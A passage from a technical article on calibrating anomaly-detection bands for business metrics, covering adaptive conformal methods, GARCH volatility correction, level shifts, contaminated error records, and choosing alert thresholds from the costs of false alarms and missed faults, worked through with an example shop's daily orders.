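For the shop's 95% band, the limit after one year is 52 percentage points, which is too large to be useful, and it takes about 52 years to fall to one point. This is a worst case, and actual coverage is usually far closer to 95%. Still, the guarantee applies only to the average over a very long run, not to any particular week.

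### Quantile tracking

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid infinite bands by adjusting the width of the band directly. If qₜ is the distance from the forecast to each limit, the rule is:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η × (errₜ − α)

They call this quantile tracking. The step η is now measured in orders, and they usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error was 1,200, η is 120, so a breach widens the shop's 95% band by 114 orders on each side and a covered day narrows it by 6. Long-run coverage is correct as long as the errors have some upper bound, even if its value is unknown.

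On forecasts of Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014, the coverage of both ACI and quantile tracking fluctuated around the 90% target at the default settings. When Angelopoulos and colleagues raised both step sizes sharply, both methods held close to 90%, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite bands. Capping ACI's bands removes its guarantee, and quantile tracking gave similar coverage, usually with narrower bands.

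Quantile tracking still adapts to an outage. When orders fall to 6,000, the error of 4,000 raises η to 400, and each breach then adds 380 orders to the limit. After nine alerts the limit is 4,204, so the tenth day of the outage triggers no alert. Once the fault is repaired, the limit falls by only 20 orders a day, so the band needs at least 171 ordinary days to return to ±784.

The "PID" in the title refers to a standard design for controllers such as thermostats, which combines a reaction to the present error with two other terms. One responds to the running total of past coverage errors, which steadies average coverage. The other is a second model, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call a scorecaster, that predicts the size of the next forecast error. If a shop's forecasts are always worse on Fridays, the scorecaster can widen Friday's band in advance.

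They tested it on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official 80% bands missed the actual value in 8 of 10 weeks, while the corrected bands missed it in 3. The scorecaster had learned from the same forecasters' mistakes in other states. When errors have no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, as it did in some of the share-price tests. Differently tuned PID controllers also respond differently after a change, so *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several of them.

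### Forecasting the size of the errors

With a fixed step, ACI and quantile tracking react equally to a count that is 10 orders outside the band and one that is 3,000 outside. The size of a miss carries information, because large errors tend to follow large errors. A GARCH model, which econometricians developed for inflation and financial returns, uses it to forecast the variance of the next error:

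s²ₜ = ω + a × e²ₜ₋₁ + b × s²ₜ₋₁

Here e is the forecast error divided by the forecaster's predicted SD, s² is the forecast variance of e, and ω, a and b are estimated from past errors. If the predicted SD is right, s is 1 and the band needs no correction.

If ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 for the shop, and s was 1 on Tuesday, when the count of 9,100 was 2.25 SDs below the forecast, then the variance for Wednesday is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.25² + 0.7 = 1.81. This raises s to 1.35 and widens the 95% band from ±784 to ±1,055. ACI would have widened it to ±801.

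Cho and Matteson built their volatility-corrected intervals on this model. Their method estimates an SD from the quantiles of a pretrained forecasting model, fits several GARCH variants to the scaled errors, picks one on held-out data and multiplies the width of the band by the forecast s. The correction is meant for series like daily bike rentals in the Washington area, where the rolling coverage of 80% bands sometimes fell below 60%. Errors grew in summer, when demand peaked, yet the bands of three pretrained models still covered 78% to 80% of values overall at one to four days ahead.

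They compared the correction with four conformal methods on the bike data, Colorado River flow, electricity demand in New York State and nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena. The table gives the typical distance, in percentage points, between rolling coverage and the 80% target for forecasts one to four steps ahead, averaged over the three pretrained models. Chance alone produces a distance of about 4 points.

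| Method | Bike rentals | River flow | Electricity | Nitrogen dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own band | 7.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| ACI | 10.4 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| Quantile tracking | 10.1 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| EnbPI | 11.1 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| SPCI | 10.2 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 16.7 |
| Volatility correction | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The volatility correction had the steadiest coverage in 34 of the 36 combinations of series, model and horizon. Surprisingly, at these short horizons every conformal method had less steady coverage than the band it was meant to improve. This does not show up in average coverage, which for ACI was between 77% and 81% on all four series. The volatility correction gave steadier coverage without widening every band. With the Chronos model at one to four steps, its bands were 6% wider than the model's own on the bike data and 11% narrower on the river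 data.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to quantile tracking because Cho and Matteson set its step to 5% of the average error. For the shop, that would be 16 orders, while Angelopoulos and colleagues' usual setting would give about 120. Cho and Matteson also tested other step sizes, but neither quantile tracking nor ACI, even at its best setting, consistently came close to the volatility correction.

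Volatility correction has a smaller advantage at the high coverage levels that matter most for alarms. At the 95% level, it still led for one to four steps, but it was less clearly ahead at longer horizons, and ACI became competitive on the river data. GARCH forecasts drift back to the long-run variance within about four to eight steps, and the outer limits depend heavily on the assumed shape of the errors. Cho and Matteson did not report results at 99%. For a business forecasting one day ahead with a 95% band, the evidence favours volatility correction, at least for series with calm and turbulent periods.

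It also adapts to faults faster than any other method here, so alerts stop sooner. With the same GARCH model, the first day at 6,000 orders widens the band to ±3,576 and the second to ±4,616, so the shop gets alerts only on those two days. But the band also narrows quickly once orders return to normal, and is back to about ±1,100 ten normal days after a two-day outage.

### When the level itself moves

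Widening the band is a poor response to a wrong forecast. After the marketplace listing raised average orders to 10,800, a forecast stuck at 10,000 needs a band of about ±1,458, from 8,542 to 11,458, to reach 95% coverage. A fault that removes 1,000 orders from an average day leaves 9,800, and only about one in a thousand such faults would raise an alert. If the forecast moves to 10,800 and the band returns to ±784, the chance of an alert is 71% again.

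This matters for reading the mean-shift simulations that Stocker and colleagues published in November 2025. The mean jumped by one SD of the noise just after the 300 calibration errors, and they kept the forecasting model fixed on purpose, so that the band had to do all the adapting. For a 90% target, coverage of the next 300 values was:

| Method | Coverage after the jump |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | about 84% |
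| Split conformal prediction on the last 50 errors before the jump | 81% |
| ACI, with three step sizes | near 90% |
| EnbPI, adding new errors and dropping old ones | near 90% |
| Weights that favour recent errors | near 90% |

ACI and EnbPI did well because both received results from after the jump. The success of the weights is harder to explain because, as Stocker and colleagues describe the design, the weights apply only to the 300 errors from before the jump, and reweighting those errors cannot show that the mean has moved. Their result for weights therefore deserves less confidence than their result for ACI.

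The shop would do better to update the forecast as well. With exponential smoothing and a smoothing parameter of 0.2, the 800-order gap shrinks by a fifth each night, to 168 orders after a week and 35 after two. Retraining also helped in *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020), which forecast the share of scheduled hours that Amazon warehouse staff would actually work. Weekly retraining cut the error by 3.9%, but it also made the forecasts jump for reasons unrelated to the data, because a neural network starts training from random values. Averaging the parameters of several good versions of the model reduced this variation by 42%.

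Change-point methods detect when a series shifted. *SPACE* (Li, Koa and Huang, 2026) uses this approach to choose how far back the error record should reach. It compares a block of the most recent errors with the errors just before it. If the recent errors rank evenly among the older ones, it extends the record a step further back and tests again, stopping at the first clear difference. It tests each added stretch both alone and together with the rest, because a long stretch of good data could otherwise hide an outdated one. SPACE is for several series forecast jointly, such as orders, revenue and sign-ups. Across seven datasets and eight forecasting models, its coverage was typically within 0.2 points of the target. Martinez Gil and colleagues weight past errors for a similar purpose in single series.

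Twenty days after a level shift, a record that starts at the shift has only 20 errors. That is enough for a 95% band but not for a 99% one, which needs 99. A business that wants the 99% band to keep false alarms rare must either wait for more errors or subtract the shift from the old data and keep using it.

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, argue that ACI and similar methods always react late. Because these methods aim for a long-run average, they cover too little after a change and then too much to compensate. Sun and Yu argue that many changes are predictable, because demand switches between a few states such as day and night or weekday and weekend. Their method keeps a separate set of errors and working error rate for each state. A model can predict the state, or the user can read it from a calendar.

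When the state is uncertain, the method combines the bands of the most probable states until their total probability reaches the nominal level. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an ordinary day and a 10% chance that marketing launches a sale, which would bring an average of 13,000 orders with an SD of 600. The ordinary state's 90% is below the nominal 95%, so the software includes both states and accepts counts from 9,216 to 10,784 and from 11,824 to 14,176. A count of 11,300 would rightly raise an alert because it is unlikely in either state. On three simulated and three real datasets, Sun and Yu report steadier coverage than existing methods, with bands of similar width.

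### Holidays and promotions

Most holidays and promotions are scheduled in advance, so a shop can adjust for them before they cause breaches. It can model the event, widen the prediction interval or suspend alerts for the day.

Modelling gives the best band if there is enough history. Suppose the shop has run four similar promotions, which averaged 13,000 orders with an SD of 600. If those figures were exactly right, the 95% band would be ±1,176 orders. Because they are estimated from only four events, the correct multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and uncertainty in the average widens the band a little more, to ±2,135. A narrow band for an annual event such as Black Friday takes years of data, unless the shop pools it with similar events or sister shops.

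Setting a band from ranked errors takes even more history. If the shop keeps holidays as a separate state and has ten a year, it needs two years of data to collect the 19 errors required for a 95% band and ten years to collect the 99 required for a 99% band. Grouping holidays with weekends is a workable compromise. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, a study of outbreak detection from patient records, splits daily counts into one series for weekdays and one for weekends and federal holidays.

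Widening the band suits days that are hard to predict but not clearly higher or lower. If the shop's errors on public holidays have an SD of 800 instead of 400, the ordinary ±784 band gives a false alarm on 33% of them. Doubling the width brings that back to 5%, but the chance of detecting a fault that removes 1,000 orders is then 24%, compared with 71% on an ordinary day. Widening works badly for a promotion that the forecast ignores. If the forecast is 10,000 orders and the promotion brings 13,000, the shop has to raise the upper limit to about 14,200. If it leaves the lower limit at 9,216, a fault during the promotion must remove about 3,800 orders before the total falls below that limit.

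Suspending alerts prevents false alarms but also misses every real fault. Fifteen suspended days are 4% of the year, but they hold about 8% of the year's sales if they bring twice the usual orders. Companies are also likely to change prices and web pages for these events, and those changes can introduce faults. A shop that suspends its band should keep a crude fixed limit, such as an alert below 5,000 orders, to catch a complete failure.

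Whichever it chooses, the shop should keep errors from event days separate from those for ordinary days. Otherwise, ten badly forecast holidays in a year of 365 daily errors are enough to set the 99% limit for ordinary days.

### When the band absorbs the anomaly

Unrecognised faults cause the same problem. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 past errors come from faults and are larger than all the others, the 99% limit comes from a fault, because it is the tenth largest error. If ten of those faults each removed more than 2,500 orders, the limit is above 2,500 when it should be about 1,030, and a new fault that removes 1,000 orders has almost no chance of raising an alert.

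*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) explains why this happens so regularly. Contamination makes a detector too cautious when the anomalies in the record tend to have larger errors than normal days, as they do with any detector that works. The shop sees fewer false alarms than it planned for, so nobody complains, and the missed faults go unnoticed.

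Deleting every breach before the next recalibration causes the opposite problem, the shrinking band described earlier. With ranked errors, each round multiplies the coverage of normal days by 0.95:

| Rounds of deletion | Coverage of normal days | Band | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | ±784 | 18 |
| 1 | 90.25% | ±663 | 36 |
| 2 | 85.7% | ±586 | 52 |

A shop that recalibrates monthly and automatically deletes days with large errors would reach that point by the second month. It has to discard faults and keep normal days that happened to have large errors, but it can't distinguish them by the size of the error alone.

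### Limiting the damage

**Capping** keeps a large error in the record but reduces it to a set maximum. It helps most when the band depends on squared errors. In the earlier example of a year with three outages, capping errors at 1,200 lowers the estimated SD from 539 to 413 and narrows the 99% band from about ±1,390 to ±1,064. With the GARCH model, a capped outage widens the next day's 95% band to ±1,264 instead of ±3,576.

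Capping does less for ranked errors. The 20 faults still occupy the top 20 places, so the limit moves to the cap. The cap must also be well above the current limit, or the band could never widen when the errors grow. These are calculations rather than field results, but capping takes little computation and needs no labels.

**Delaying updates** means leaving the latest days out of the record until someone has had time to notice a fault. Public-health agencies have long done this with the EARS outbreak-detection rules. According to *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China*, the C1 rule compares today's count with the mean and SD of the previous seven days, and the C2 rule uses the seven days that ended three days ago. An outbreak that grows over several days quickly raises C1's baseline, while C2 compares the first three days with data from before the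 outbreak.

*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared C1 and C2 on a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. At nearly equal false alarm rates of about one day in 200, C1 detected 13% of outbreaks on the first day and C2 detected 33%. These percentages are consistent with 2 and 5 outbreaks out of 15, so they are weak evidence for the size of the gain. Both rules had the same average sensitivity over the whole outbreak, which suggests that the delay made detection earlier more than it increased detection overall.

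Delaying the forecast update after a real change adds few false alarms. When the shop's level rises to 10,800 and 52% of normal days breach the band, keeping the old forecast for two more days adds about one false alarm. A two-day delay doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices for a month.

**Amazon treats short anomalies and lasting shifts differently.** Each week, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues' system compares actual attendance with the previous week's forecast. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the system records the value as missing, and the forecasting model fills the gap. When one warehouse closed for a week, the zeros in its history raised the average error of later forecasts to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the zeros marked as missing, the error was 0.04.

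After a real change, a filter like this would keep rejecting new values indefinitely, since every value at the new level looks anomalous. Amazon's system therefore stops filtering when an anomaly lasts too long and treats it as a change point. Staff still have to flag long anomalies by hand, though this was rare in Amazon's case. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues list safely separating anomalies from change points as an unsolved problem, and their evidence for the filter comes from a single closure. For the shop, a rule that readmits values after seven days would protect the forecast from most outages but delay its response to a real shift by a week.

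*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025), a system from Google, uses a language model to decide whether a change in the series has lasted. When a value falls outside the band, the software waits for enough later data, then gives the model the values from before and after it. If a server's processor use jumps from 30% to 95% and settles at 60%, the model should classify the change as lasting, and the software retrains the forecaster on the new data. If the model classifies the value as a one-off, the software replaces it with the forecast.

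Devireddy and Huang scored the detector before and after retraining by the probability that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal value, where 0.5 is guessing. The score improved on most datasets. The largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.85 and the largest loss from 0.92 to 0.69. Losses often came where the original detector was already good. They did not compare their method with retraining on all the data, so it isn't clear how much the language model contributed. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and current models may judge better. The wait is a bigger obstacle for the shop, because the model in the processor example is given 25 later values, which is a few minutes of server data but almost a month of daily orders.

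**Human labels** have the best evidence. Bashari and colleagues sorted the record by error size, had people label the 50 largest, and removed only those that were truly anomalous. They compared this with leaving the record alone and with deleting the largest errors unseen, in the same proportion as the true share of anomalies. The target false alarm rate was 1%, and the results are averages over six image datasets:

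| Anomalies in the record | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, largest deleted | False alarms, labelled anomalies removed | Gain in detection from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

The gain is relative to no cleaning. Deleting the largest errors produced up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as intended, even though the researchers gave the method the exact number of anomalies to expect, which no business knows. Using labels kept the false alarm rate at or just under 1%. The choice of which errors to label also mattered. When people labelled 50 at random and built a small clean record from them, the detector never raised an alert, because a 1% rate requires at least 99 errors in the record.

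Daily orders, unlike the images, are not independent of one another, so the figures may not carry over exactly. The mathematical guarantee also covers only about three labels for a year of daily errors at the 1% level, although the method kept working in tests beyond that limit. A shop can still copy the procedure easily, because its incident log already labels some days and reviewing the year's 20 largest errors is a small job.

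Labels arrive late, so they work best together with a delay. On Tuesday night the shop can leave the count of 9,100 out of the history for two days, by which time the payment logs should show whether it belongs there. The delay also stops a smoothing forecast from dropping by 180 orders because of one bad day.

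## How wide the band should be: false alarms, missed anomalies and their costs

Once a band is calibrated, the company still has to choose its nominal level. A higher level means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The best width depends on how often faults occur, how large they are and what each kind of mistake costs.

### Counting the alerts

Suppose the shop belongs to the company with 1,000 daily metrics described earlier. On a day when nothing is wrong, calibrated 95% bands produce 50 false alarms on average, 99% bands produce 10, and 99.9% bands produce 1. If the company checks every metric hourly, the averages are 1,200, 240 and 24 a day.

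A fault that removes 10% of the shop's orders, or 2.5 SDs, breaches the band on its first day with probability Φ(2.5 − z), where z is the band's multiplier. This probability is 71% for the 95% band, as given earlier, 47% for the 99% band and 21% for the 99.9% band.

Neither number gives the precision, which also depends on the base rate, the share of days on which a metric has a fault. With r for the base rate, D for the detection probability and α for the breach rate on normal days:

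precision = r × D / [r × D + (1 − r) × α]

If the base rate is 1% and every fault is a drop of 2.5 SDs, then on an average day 10 of the 1,000 metrics have a fault and 990 do not:

| Band | Limits for the shop | False alarms a day | Faults caught, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±784 | 49.5 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 99% | ±1,030 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 32% |
| 99.9% | ±1,316 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 68% |

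With the 99% bands, staff investigate about 15 alerts a day and find fewer than five faults. If faults are ten times rarer, precision falls to 1.4%, 4.5% and 18%. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson formalised it for computer security, where even a very accurate detector raises too many false alerts because attacks are rare.

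In real data, precision also rises with the size of the deviation. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), 25% of the alerts for weak outliers were useful, compared with 66% for stronger ones. The study used past hospital records, so it shows the pattern but doesn't indicate what percentages a shop should expect.

### The chance that something is wrong

Google Cloud's "anomaly probability" would be about 97.6% for Tuesday's count of 9,100, but that is not the chance of a fault. According to *The ML.DETECT_ANOMALIES function*, the documentation for a related function, the software calculates the score from the actual value, the forecast and the variance, so the score doesn't account for the base rate of faults.

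To estimate the chance of a fault on Tuesday, the shop needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a count is on a day with a fault than on a normal day. For normal errors, a fault that removes δ SDs, and a count z SDs below the forecast:

likelihood ratio = exp(δ × z − δ²/2)

Tuesday's count of 9,100 was 2.25 SDs below the forecast, so for a fault of 2.5 SDs the ratio is exp(2.5) = 12.2. Before anyone saw the count, the odds of a fault were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 12.2 gives odds of 0.123 to 1, so the probability of a fault is 11%, even though the count's score is 97.6%.

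The sample output in Google Cloud's *Detect anomalies in multiple time series with the TimesFM model* shows how misleading the name "anomaly probability" can be. In one hour, customers took 13 bike-share trips, and the band ran from about −2.0 to 27.6, centred on 12.8. The forecast was almost exactly right, yet the score is 0.38. For normal errors, one minus the p-value would be about 0.02, so the score may not even measure distance accurately near the centre of the band.

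*Anomaly + Forecast*, a help page from the product analytics company Amplitude, encourages the same misreading. It suggests telling colleagues "with 95% confidence that this data point represents an unexpected change", although the 95% is only the band's nominal level.

### What products do by default

Default settings vary widely. Amplitude's faster-adapting mode uses 95%, as Google Cloud does, while Snowflake uses 99% and notes that users may want 99.99% or higher. AWS's *class AnomalyDetectionAlarm (construct)* gives Amazon's cloud monitoring alarm a default of 2 SDs, and Datadog's *Algorithms* suggests 2 or 3. Adobe's *Alerts overview* lists five levels from 90% to 99.9%. The IT management company ServiceNow normally uses 3 SDs, according to ServiceNow's *Metric bounds sensitivity*, but its software widens the band to 5 SDs if it judges a metric to be too sensitive. If errors follow the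 bell curve and the bands are calibrated, these settings have the following effects:

| Setting | Where it applies | False alarms a day, 1,000 metrics | Chance of catching the 10% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Amplitude, Google Cloud | 50 | 71% |
| 2 SDs | AWS | 46 | 69% |
| 99% | Snowflake | 10 | 47% |
| 3 SDs | ServiceNow, normal setting | 2.7 | 31% |
| 99.9% | Adobe, highest level | 1 | 21% |
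| 99.99% | Snowflake, suggested alternative | 0.1 | 8% |
| 5 SDs | ServiceNow, after widening | 0.0006 | 0.6% |

The number of false alarms therefore varies by a factor of 18 between products at their default settings. Snowflake's suggestion of 99.99% makes more sense for hourly data, where it gives 2.4 false alarms a day on 1,000 metrics. But setting a 99.99% band from ranked errors requires 9,999 past errors, or about 14 months of hourly data.

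ServiceNow's automatic widening looks risky. The software treats a metric as too sensitive if 95% of its values lie within 2 SDs of the average, but a normal distribution has 95.4% of its values in that range. An ordinary series would therefore get a band of 5 SDs, which would almost never catch the 10% fault.

Snowflake's *Detecting anomalies in data quality* tells users to lower the sensitivity if there are too many false positives and raise it if there are too many false negatives. This is reasonable, but a team that sees every false alarm will learn of a missed anomaly only if somebody finds the fault another way. Adjusting the sensitivity based on the errors the team notices will therefore tend to make bands too wide.

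Users also misunderstand the percentages. In the forum post *Adobe Analytics Alerts* (2022), a customer who had chosen the 99.75% threshold complained of ten emails a day about visits 30% below expectations, and wanted to hear only when visits were 99.75% below. The customer had misread the setting, but the band also looks badly calibrated, because a calibrated band would trigger about one email a month if the alert checked one series every hour for low values only. An answer to another forum question, *What does 99.9% threshold mean?*, equates 99% with 3 SDs. The correct multiplier for normal errors is 2.58, and a 3 SD band would cause only about a quarter as many false alarms as a 99% band.

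### The price of a misjudged SD

These counts assume that the software has the right SD. If the shop's true SD is 500 and the software uses 400, every limit is 20% too close to the forecast. The table assumes that all 1,000 metrics have the same problem:

| Nominal level | False alarms a day, correct SD | False alarms a day, true SD 500 | Increase | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 117 | 2.3 times | 12% falls to 5% |
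| 99% | 10 | 39 | 3.9 times | 32% falls to 11% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 times | 68% falls to 24% |

The increase is larger at higher levels because the tails of the bell curve thin out quickly. A company that chooses a 99.9% band to keep alerts rare is therefore most affected by a wrong SD. An error of this size is realistic. The exponential smoothing bands that covered 71% to 87% instead of 95% would produce 130 to 290 false alarms a day on 1,000 metrics.

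The shop makes the opposite error when variability falls: its bands are then too wide and miss more faults. If the true SD is 320 and the software uses 400, the 99% bands produce only 1.3 false alarms a day, but they catch the loss of 1,000 orders 46% of the time, compared with 71% for a calibrated 99% band.

### Putting prices on the mistakes

To compare bands, the shop needs a cost for each type of mistake. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed anomaly. The expected cost per day is:

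(1 − r) × α × C_F + r × (1 − D) × C_M

All the costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how easily people get this wrong. A published set of costs for bank loans charged nothing for refusing a customer who would have defaulted, and 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, to represent the lost profit. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money in both cases, so the profit should instead be counted as a gain from approving a customer who repays.

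The shop would make the equivalent mistake by treating a correct alert as free. If every investigation costs $100, and a missed fault does $5,100 more damage than one caught on the first day, the net cost of a miss is $5,000, because the shop saves the cost of investigating. Subtracting that cost matters more for small faults. If the extra damage is $150, the net cost of a miss is only $50.

With a base rate of 1%, a false alarm costing $100 and faults of 2.5 SDs, the expected cost per metric per day is:

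| Band | Miss costs $5,000 | Miss costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $19.68 | $6.42 |
| 99% | $27.50 | $3.64 |
| 99.9% | $39.37 | $4.03 |
| No alerts at all | $50.00 | $5.00 |

Of the three bands, the 95% band costs the least when a miss costs $5,000, and the 99% band costs the least when a miss costs $500. At $500 per miss, the 95% band costs more than having no alerts, because its false alarms cost more than it saves by catching faults.

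Misjudging the SD can have the same effect. If the true SD is 500 and the software uses 400, the 99% band costs $6.52 a day in the $500 case. The shop would do better with no alerts, at $5.00 a day, although a calibrated 99% band would cost only $4.58.

### The best limit

The shop does not have to choose among three standard levels. For any count, let p be the probability of a fault given that count. Ignoring it costs p × C_M on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_F. An alert is therefore worth raising when p is at least:

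p* = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

This is Elkan's rule for two outcomes, with costs measured as above. The threshold is 2.0% when a miss costs $5,000 and 16.7% when it costs $500. It can therefore be right to investigate a count that is probably normal. Elkan makes the same point about refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Tuesday's count of 9,100 had an 11% chance of reflecting a fault, so the shop should investigate it if missing a fault costs $5,000 but not if it costs $500. The shop can't decide this from the band alone, because 9,100 is outside the 95% band and inside the 99% band whatever the costs are.

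The same rule gives a limit in advance. The odds of a fault after seeing the count are r/(1 − r) times the likelihood ratio, so the shop should raise an alert when the likelihood ratio is at least:

λ = [(1 − r) / r] × (C_F / C_M)

With normal errors and a fault of δ SDs, taking logarithms turns this into a distance below the forecast:

z* = δ/2 + ln(λ)/δ

When a miss costs $5,000, λ is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, and z* is 1.25 + 0.683/2.5 = 1.52 SDs. The shop should investigate any day with fewer than about 9,390 orders. This limit causes false alarms on 6.4% of normal days, catches 84% of faults and costs $14.54 a day, about a quarter less than the 95% band costs. When a miss costs $500, λ is 19.8 and the limit moves to 2.44 SDs, or about 9,020 orders. This limit causes false alarms on 0.7% of normal days, catches 52% of faults and costs $3.11 a day.

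The shop will not know its costs exactly, but a rough estimate is good enough as long as it is not off by a factor of ten. If a miss really costs $5,000 and the shop assumes $2,500, it sets the limit at 1.80 SDs and pays 8% more than necessary. If it assumes $500, it pays 69% more.

The base rate can also change from day to day. Suppose 5% of days with a new release of the checkout software have a fault. A count of 9,100 on a release day then has a 39% chance of reflecting a fault, instead of 11%. In the $500 case, the limit rises from about 9,020 to 9,290 orders, so the shop should investigate counts between those two limits only on release days. Elkan proves a general formula for this adjustment, which holds as long as only the base rate has changed.

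A more accurate forecast saves more than any of this tuning. If the shop reduces the SD of its errors from 400 to 300, the same loss of 1,000 orders is 3.33 SDs. In the $5,000 case, the daily cost at the best limit then falls from $14.54 to $6.63.

### Drops, surges and unequal limits

The best limit above is one-sided because the shop was looking for lost orders. With an ordinary two-sided band, half the false alarms fall on days with unusually many orders. If a 5% false alarm rate is acceptable and only drops matter, the shop can put the whole 5% on the low side. The limit is then 1.645 SDs below the forecast, or 9,342 orders, and the chance of catching the 10% fault rises from 71% to 80%. At a 1% false alarm rate, it rises from 47% to 57%.

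AWS and Adobe let users choose alerts for high values only, low values only or both. A company should check whether its software's percentage applies to each limit or to the whole band. Adobe's *Anomaly Detection* states with 95% confidence that values will be above the lower limit, and with 95% confidence that they will be below the upper limit. If both descriptions are accurate, 5% of normal values lie beyond each limit, so the two limits form a 90% band. On 1,000 metrics checked daily, that band would produce 100 false alarms a day, compared with 50 for a 95% band.

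Surges can matter too. A pricing mistake that lists a $200 coat at $2 would sharply increase orders, and a software error could record each order twice. If such faults occur on 0.2% of days, add 2.5 SDs and cost $2,000 each when missed, the formula gives an upper limit 2.53 SDs above the forecast. With the earlier lower limit for a $5,000 miss, the band runs from about 9,390 to 11,010. The forecast of 10,000 is well below the centre of this band, so a user could not set it in most of the products above by entering a single nominal level.

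### When nobody knows how large the fault will be

The formula needs a fault size, which the shop won't know in advance. The choice of band matters most for faults of middling size:

| Orders lost | In SDs | 95% band | 99% band | 99.9% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 1.25 | 24% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 2.5 | 71% | 47% | 21% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

A company that only needs to detect complete outages can use a 99.9% band and miss almost none of them. No daily band of reasonable width will reliably catch a 5% loss on its first day. Detecting a loss that small takes a sharper forecast or a rule that combines several days or metrics.

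If faults can be of several sizes, the shop can multiply the likelihood ratio for each size by the cost of a miss and by the share of faults of that size, then add the results. An alert is worthwhile when the sum reaches (1 − r)/r × C_F.

Suppose faults are equally likely to remove 400, 1,000 or 2,000 orders, and a miss costs $5 for every lost order. The best limit is 1.84 SDs, or about 9,265 orders. A shop that assumed every fault would remove 1,000 orders would use 1.52 SDs and pay about 7% more. A rough guess at the fault size is therefore much better than a default band not chosen for the business.

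### Faults that last until someone notices

So far, each missed fault has had a fixed cost. In a factory, the cost grows with time, because a badly adjusted machine keeps producing defective parts until somebody stops it. Factories faced this harder problem long before software companies did, and their engineers watch machines with control charts, which plot measurements from regular samples and raise an alarm when one crosses a limit. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) credits Duncan's 1956 work with the first cost model for choosing a chart's settings. Engineers call this approach economic design.

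*Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) sets out the standard cost model. A cycle begins with the process working normally, continues through a fault and its discovery, and ends with the repair. The model adds up the costs of sampling, false alarms, production during normal and faulty periods, and finding and repairing the cause, then divides the total by the average cycle length. The engineer picks the settings that minimize the result.

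The main difference from the earlier formula is the time to discovery. If each check has an independent chance D of catching the fault, discovery takes 1/D checks on average. For the shop's 10% fault, that is 1.4 days with the 95% band, 2.1 with the 99% band and 4.7 with the 99.9% band, provided the forecast doesn't follow the orders down in the meantime. If a new fault starts on 1% of days and each day of delay has the same price as a miss did before, the daily costs are roughly:

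| Band | Each missed day costs $5,000 | Each missed day costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $26 | $7.0 |
| 99% | $57 | $6.6 |
| 99.9% | $183 | $18.4 |

Wide bands are more expensive when faults last longer. In the $500 case, the 99.9% band cost only slightly more than the 99% band when each fault lasted one day, but it costs almost three times as much when faults persist.

The calculation assumes that each check is independent of the last. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi showed that Lorenzen and Vance's widely used general formula from 1986 is wrong for charts that accumulate evidence from past samples. They found errors of up to 20% in simulations, and they recommend choosing the settings by simulation instead. A company that monitors its daily metrics with a rule that accumulates evidence this way should do the same.

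### When staff can't investigate every alert

The limit set by the cost formula can produce more alerts than staff have time to investigate. If the whole company used the 1.52 SD limit, its 1,000 metrics would produce about 72 alerts a day, about eight of them real. If staff can investigate only ten alerts a day and look only at drops, the limit has to widen to about 2.56 SDs, and they find just under five of the ten daily faults.

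This also gives a way to estimate what the staff shortage costs. An alert at the new limit has a 21% chance of being a real fault. Investigating it costs $100 and, if a miss costs $5,000, would avoid more than $1,000 of damage on average. In that case the company should pay for more investigations before it widens its bands.

A fixed limit also suits a fixed workload poorly, because the number of alerts varies from day to day. Even if the metrics are independent, a limit that averages ten alerts a day produces more than ten on about four days in ten, and the count varies more when a holiday affects many metrics. The alternative is to rank the alerts and work down the list until time runs out, which Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) propose for security teams in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

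They gave each alert a combined score based on five features, including its severity, how rare that type of alert was, and how many different types had occurred on the same machine around the same time. They then measured the probability that a random real alert ranked above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across eight datasets, this probability averaged 0.92 for the combined score and 0.72 for severity alone. The datasets came from one company network and four test environments, so the evidence is about cybersecurity, where attacks leave traces in many places at once, while a drop in orders may leave fewer.

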